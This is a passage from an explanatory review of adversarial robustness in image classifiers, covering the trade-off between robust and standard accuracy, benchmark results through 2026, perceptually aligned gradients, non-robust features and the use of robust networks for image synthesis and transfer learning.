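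Most of the benefit came from the extra images rather than their labels. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues found that using the true labels of the extra images added at most one percentage point of robust accuracy. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently developed a similar method in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best existing methods reached 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding the remaining training images without labels raised this to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% reached with all the labels.

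The effect of robust training on standard accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker can make. For small rotations and shifts of the image, standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% with robust training and to 95.8% with robust self-training.

### Whether more data widens or narrows the gap

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on different numbers of labelled images. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of images grew, which suggested to them that unlimited data could close it. Tsipras and colleagues had observed almost the reverse, with adversarial training helping standard accuracy when there were few images and beginning to hurt it as more were added.

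Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that a gap can widen and then narrow within a single model. Each feature is Gaussian, with its mean at a distance $\mu$ from zero on the label's side. The classifier is linear, and its weights have a fixed maximum size. Ordinary training averages each feature times its label ($\pm 1$) over the training examples, then gives the feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of that average. Robust training does this only when the average is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, and ignores the other features because an attacker could reverse them.

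With very few examples, the averages are mostly noise, so ignoring the small ones does little harm. As examples accumulate, even small averages become informative, but only the ordinary classifier uses them, so the gap widens. If $\varepsilon$ is below $\mu$, the averages eventually settle above $\varepsilon$, the robust classifier starts using the features too, and the gap closes. If $\varepsilon$ is above $\mu$, the averages settle below $\varepsilon$, the robust classifier then ignores the features permanently, and the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

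The turning point moves to larger datasets as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$. Experiments with different networks and budgets could therefore fall on different sides of it, which might explain the conflicting observations. No one has shown that this happened on CIFAR-10. The theorem also uses a linear loss to measure the gap. Robust training never beats ordinary training under this loss, so the theorem cannot explain the early benefit that the MIT researchers saw.

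More data can even raise the robust classifier's own loss on unmodified inputs, as Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) showed for the same Gaussian model in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. Against a weak attacker, this loss always falls as data accumulate. When $\varepsilon$ is just below $\mu$, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again, and once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\mu$, it keeps rising after some point. The CIFAR-10 results look more like the weak-attacker case, since half a million extra images raised the standard accuracy of robust networks by about five points.

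### Larger networks, generated images and mixed models

Later progress is easier to follow because researchers began to use the same test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, in case a defence withstands AutoAttack but not other attacks.

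The next gains came from combining extra images with much larger networks. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) lists the leading CIFAR-10 entries in June 2021. The top two came from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020). Both used a 70-layer network, while Carmon and colleagues had used 28 layers.

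Generated images can replace extra photographs. Engineers train an image generator on the original training set and add its images to the robust training data. *Fixing Data Augmentation* reached 88.50% standard and 64.58% robust accuracy this way. Its best model with extra photographs was about two points more robust. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) continued this approach with better generators.

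MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024, changes a robust network after training by suppressing small fluctuations of its internal features around their averages. This leaves an attacker less to exploit. The table compares CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Model | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
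| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

From TRADES onwards, standard and robust accuracy both rose at every step. An engineer with a fixed network and dataset may still have to give up some of one to gain more of the other, but larger networks and more data have improved both.

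MixedNUTS (2024) takes another approach, mixing the predictions of a standard network and a robust one without training either further. The robust network needs enough weight that an attack on the standard one cannot determine the combined prediction. MixedNUTS has a standard accuracy of 95.23%, the highest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget that Bunzel (2026) compared in *VanillaBench*.

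### The gap in 2026

RobustBench gives the standard accuracy of each robust model, but not the accuracy a similar network would achieve with ordinary training. In July 2026, Bunzel added this comparison for 186 models. Where published results for the same architecture were missing, Bunzel used results for a related one. The table shows how much lower the robust models' accuracy was on average, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

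| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

These averages include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate the accuracy loss for the best recent models. MixedNUTS is only 0.11 points less accurate than its baseline, though that baseline has a related architecture rather than the same one. Among the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models whose baseline has the same architecture, the smallest gap is 2.18 points. MeanSparse, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture, which reaches 99.5%.

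A few models exceed their baselines, by 0.40 points at most. The largest margin, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, again depends on an approximate match. The best exactly matched model in that group is 0.84 points below its baseline. One ImageNet model exceeds an exactly matched baseline by 0.39 points. However, Bunzel took many ImageNet baselines from the networks' original training recipes, even where later recipes give higher accuracy, so such a small margin is weak evidence that the model became robust without losing accuracy.

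Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate. Differences in training data add further uncertainty. About a quarter of the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models used additional data, which can also help ordinary training, as the self-training results show. Comparing these models with networks trained only on the standard dataset can make robustness appear to reduce accuracy less than it does.

The newest RobustBench models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, but work on training methods has continued. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images on which an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can change the network's prediction. Training with weaker perturbations on these images hardly changed the network's robustness and could raise its standard accuracy. Doing the same for the other images made the network much less robust.

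Their method therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary. It also crops or flips each image in two different ways, attacks both versions and blends the results. A penalty pushes the model's prediction for the blended image towards its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

Compared with PGD training, Wang and colleagues raised the standard accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. With a larger network, standard accuracy barely changed, from 87.49% to 87.54%, while robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. They used no extra images, so these results are not directly comparable with the top leaderboard results. Bunzel's baseline for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 is 93.02%, so a gap of more than nine points in standard accuracy remains for a small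 network trained on the standard dataset alone.

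## What robust models learn, and why their gradients look meaningful

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy and also changes which parts of an image a network responds to. Tsipras and colleagues examined this change through the input gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$, which PGD uses to attack an image. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, so researchers can also display it as a picture.

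### Gradients that follow edges and shapes

For MNIST, the MIT researchers coloured positive gradient values blue and negative ones red. For photographs, they clipped gradient values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1, with no other processing. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges and shapes of the objects. Researchers now call gradients perceptually aligned when they highlight or produce recognisable features.

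A gradient describes only very small changes, so Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets large enough to alter a picture visibly. On CIFAR-10 they allowed an ℓ2 change of 4.7, fifteen times the training budget of 0.314. On Restricted ImageNet they allowed 40, compared with 1 in training. For MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm, the two budgets were the same. Pictures altered to fool a standard network still looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those altered to fool a robust network took on features of another class and could often pass for members of it.

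They then blended each original with its altered version, gradually shifting the weight from one to the other. For robust networks, this gave a smooth, plausible transition between classes. Such transitions had mostly come from image generators like generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. GANs and adversarial training both set a minimising process against a maximising one. The MIT researchers guessed that this explains the resemblance, but did not test it.

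Tsipras and colleagues showed example images but did not measure how closely the gradients align with features people perceive, and they called the gradient experiments "only exploratory". Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore, so its predictions have to depend more on what people can see.

A linear classifier shows how this can work, because its input gradient is a multiple of its weights. In the two-feature example that illustrated Kumano's result, the standard classifier relies mostly on the second feature, although the class means differ mainly in the first. Its gradient is about 79° from the line joining the means, so moving an input along it does little to make the input resemble the other class. The robust classifier relies mostly on the first feature, and the angle falls to about 6°. In *Adversarial Examples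 Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved that for Gaussian classes, in the worst case, the robust classifier's gradient is closer to the line joining the means.

### Whether non-robust features carry real information

If robust networks are less accurate because they ignore patterns people cannot see, those patterns should help classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues, from the same MIT group, tested this prediction.

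1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Give each training image a new label, either a random class or the next class in the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
3. Use PGD to alter the image so that the standard network assigns it the new label. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget is 0.5, so the picture still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and new labels, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

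| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With shifted labels, a network that learned from the visible content would do worse, because it would call dogs frogs. The 43.7% accuracy therefore indicates that the tiny changes contained patterns that also identify real frogs. The result with random labels is weaker evidence, because PGD can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and a network could learn from those.

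Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until a robust network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations for both, then gave it the training image's label. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% standard accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On the original data, ordinary training gave 95.3% standard and 0% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%. Ordinary training therefore produced a partly robust network when only the data changed, although creating that data required a network that had already been adversarially trained.

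In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples exploit faults in a single network. Nakkiran modified PGD to fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten similar networks still gave the correct label. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack succeeded against that network 98.6% of the time. The images fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images, a network trained on them was 2.5% accurate on the real test set. It gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content.

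In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result but replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Fixing the faults, they said, would leave the useful but non-robust features in place. They added that Nakkiran's examples rarely fooled other networks, which fits their view that attacks transfer when networks have learned the same non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that a network can learn from images that seem mislabelled, and treats "adversarial bugs" as a separate category.

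The reply gives convincing evidence that useful non-robust features exist, but how strongly networks prefer them depends on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, the network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted one 40.4%, so the visible content had more influence. With ℓ2 attacks, the correct label was more common, at 33.2% compared with 27.3% for the shifted one.

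These experiments show that photographs contain features that help prediction but are easy to reverse, like the weak features in the MIT proof, but not that an accurate classifier needs them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple distribution for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds a non-robust one.

The experiments also suggest that a standard network's noisy gradient may accurately reflect features people cannot recognise. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that make explanations of such a network more readable can hide features it uses.

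### Image synthesis and transfer to new tasks

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used aligned gradients to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of a class, drew a blurry starting image from it, and applied PGD to raise the classifier's score for that class. They also used variations of this method to fill in missing regions, sharpen small images and turn horses into zebras.

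On ImageNet, the generated images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. This comparison is misleading because the score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, and Santurkar and colleagues had optimised their images to raise a classifier's confidence. Their images did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better).

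The ImageNet classifier had a standard accuracy of only 45%, so a network can contain enough visual detail to generate recognisable pictures and still classify poorly. Robustness also did not guarantee that a classifier had learned to recognise the right object. Some classifiers trained under the ℓ∞ norm to separate horses from zebras appeared to rely on the background, and following their gradients did not produce a meaningful translation between the two animals.

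Researchers still use these gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to find meaningful changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. These gradients also create a privacy risk. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of more robust face classifiers generally show eyes, noses and mouths more clearly, and better-aligned gradients make it easier to reconstruct private training data.

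Robust networks can also be a better starting point for new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard and robust ImageNet networks on 12 other image datasets. They first kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its internal features. The robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets. The gain averaged 5.2 points, but ranged from almost nothing on several datasets to 21.1 points on CIFAR-100. When Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network for each task, the average advantage fell to about 0.75 points, and standard networks were very slightly ahead on two datasets.

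The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that strong robustness erases fine detail that some tasks require. When they shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR-10's resolution and enlarged them again, the other datasets behaved much like CIFAR-10.

Standard accuracy still mattered for transfer. Among six networks trained with a budget of 3, the one with 66.1% ImageNet accuracy reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after retraining, and the one with 41.0% reached 96.0%. Robustness can therefore improve transfer even though the standard accuracy lost to it makes transfer worse.

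### Why robustness and aligned gradients go together

The effect also appears without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. They had trained the underlying network on images with random noise added, rather than on adversarial examples. Large perturbations of an image still produced features of the target class, though the results often lacked overall coherence, showing, for example, several overlapping solar dishes. PGD tended to produce a single object when the noise was greater and to scatter features across the image when there was less. Kaur and colleagues left the cause open.

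Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks directly for aligned gradients, without any perturbed images. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the network's score for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The second term is small when the gradient and this direction point the same way, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

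The simplest choice of $g$ points from the current image to an arbitrary training image of class $t$. A more principled choice uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model estimates which changes make an image more probable, either in general or as a member of a given class. Subtracting the general estimate from the class-specific one gives the changes that make the class more probable.

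Ganz and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned, one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
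| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Aligning gradients made models substantially more robust but reduced standard accuracy more than adversarial training did. But training with the diffusion model's gradients improved both measures for a vision transformer, a more flexible network that tends to overfit small datasets. Its standard accuracy rose from 80.51% to 85.75% and its ℓ2 robust accuracy from 0.87% to 61.02%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the method acted as a useful regulariser.

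The result for one image per class makes it less clear that human-like perception causes the robustness. The direction towards a single arbitrary photograph of a frog captures little of what people recognise as a frog, yet using it produced much of the ℓ2 robustness. Part of the benefit may come simply from discouraging noisy gradients.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to an image has one part that runs along the surface, towards other natural images, and another that leads off it. The gradient divides in the same way. If a network hardly reacts to changes that lead off the surface, the off-surface part of its gradient must be small, so the gradient points towards other natural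 images and looks meaningful.

Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network must stay sensitive along the surface to tell the training images apart. Sensitivity in other directions does not help with that, so training can remove it with little loss.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 networks trained with several methods and strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the directions along the surface, then added random noise along or away from the surface and measured how much the predictions changed. They measured alignment by comparing each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, using a standard score for how similar two images look.

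Moderate robust training made the networks less sensitive to changes leading away from the surface and left their sensitivity along it almost unchanged. Alignment rose and peaked at an intermediate training strength. With stronger training, the networks also became less sensitive along the surface, and both alignment and standard accuracy fell. This supports the explanation and suggests that excessive robustness makes a network ignore real differences between images. However, Srinivas and colleagues did not prove that robust training must have this effect, and the diffusion model was only a substitute for the ideal classifier.

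Their account does not fit easily with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who found useful information in changes people cannot see. If the autoencoder discards faint but predictive patterns when it compresses an image, the test would classify changes to those patterns as moving away from the surface. Making a model less sensitive to them could then reduce its accuracy after all.

### How closely robust models match human perception

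Robust networks match some human judgements better. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on BAPPS, a benchmark of which images people find similar. Robust training raised one version's score from 69.1% to 74.1%.

A readable gradient doesn't necessarily show how a network reaches its decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. For instance, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradients of the scores but not the predicted probabilities.

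Direct comparisons with people also show a gap. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between two categories for the pictures. On pictures designed to divide other pairs of networks, each of the four robust classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than the majority choice of other participants did. The same was true of 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs.

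Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network passed that threshold. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Many of the samples still looked like noise to people.

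Across 18 networks, this number of directions fell as robust accuracy rose. Even the most robust networks assigned high confidence to vastly more images than people would, and their samples began to resemble their class only in the few classes with the fewest directions. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so samples that meet the 90% threshold are unusual even for them. A network can therefore have meaningful gradients around real photographs and still be confidently wrong about images far from them.
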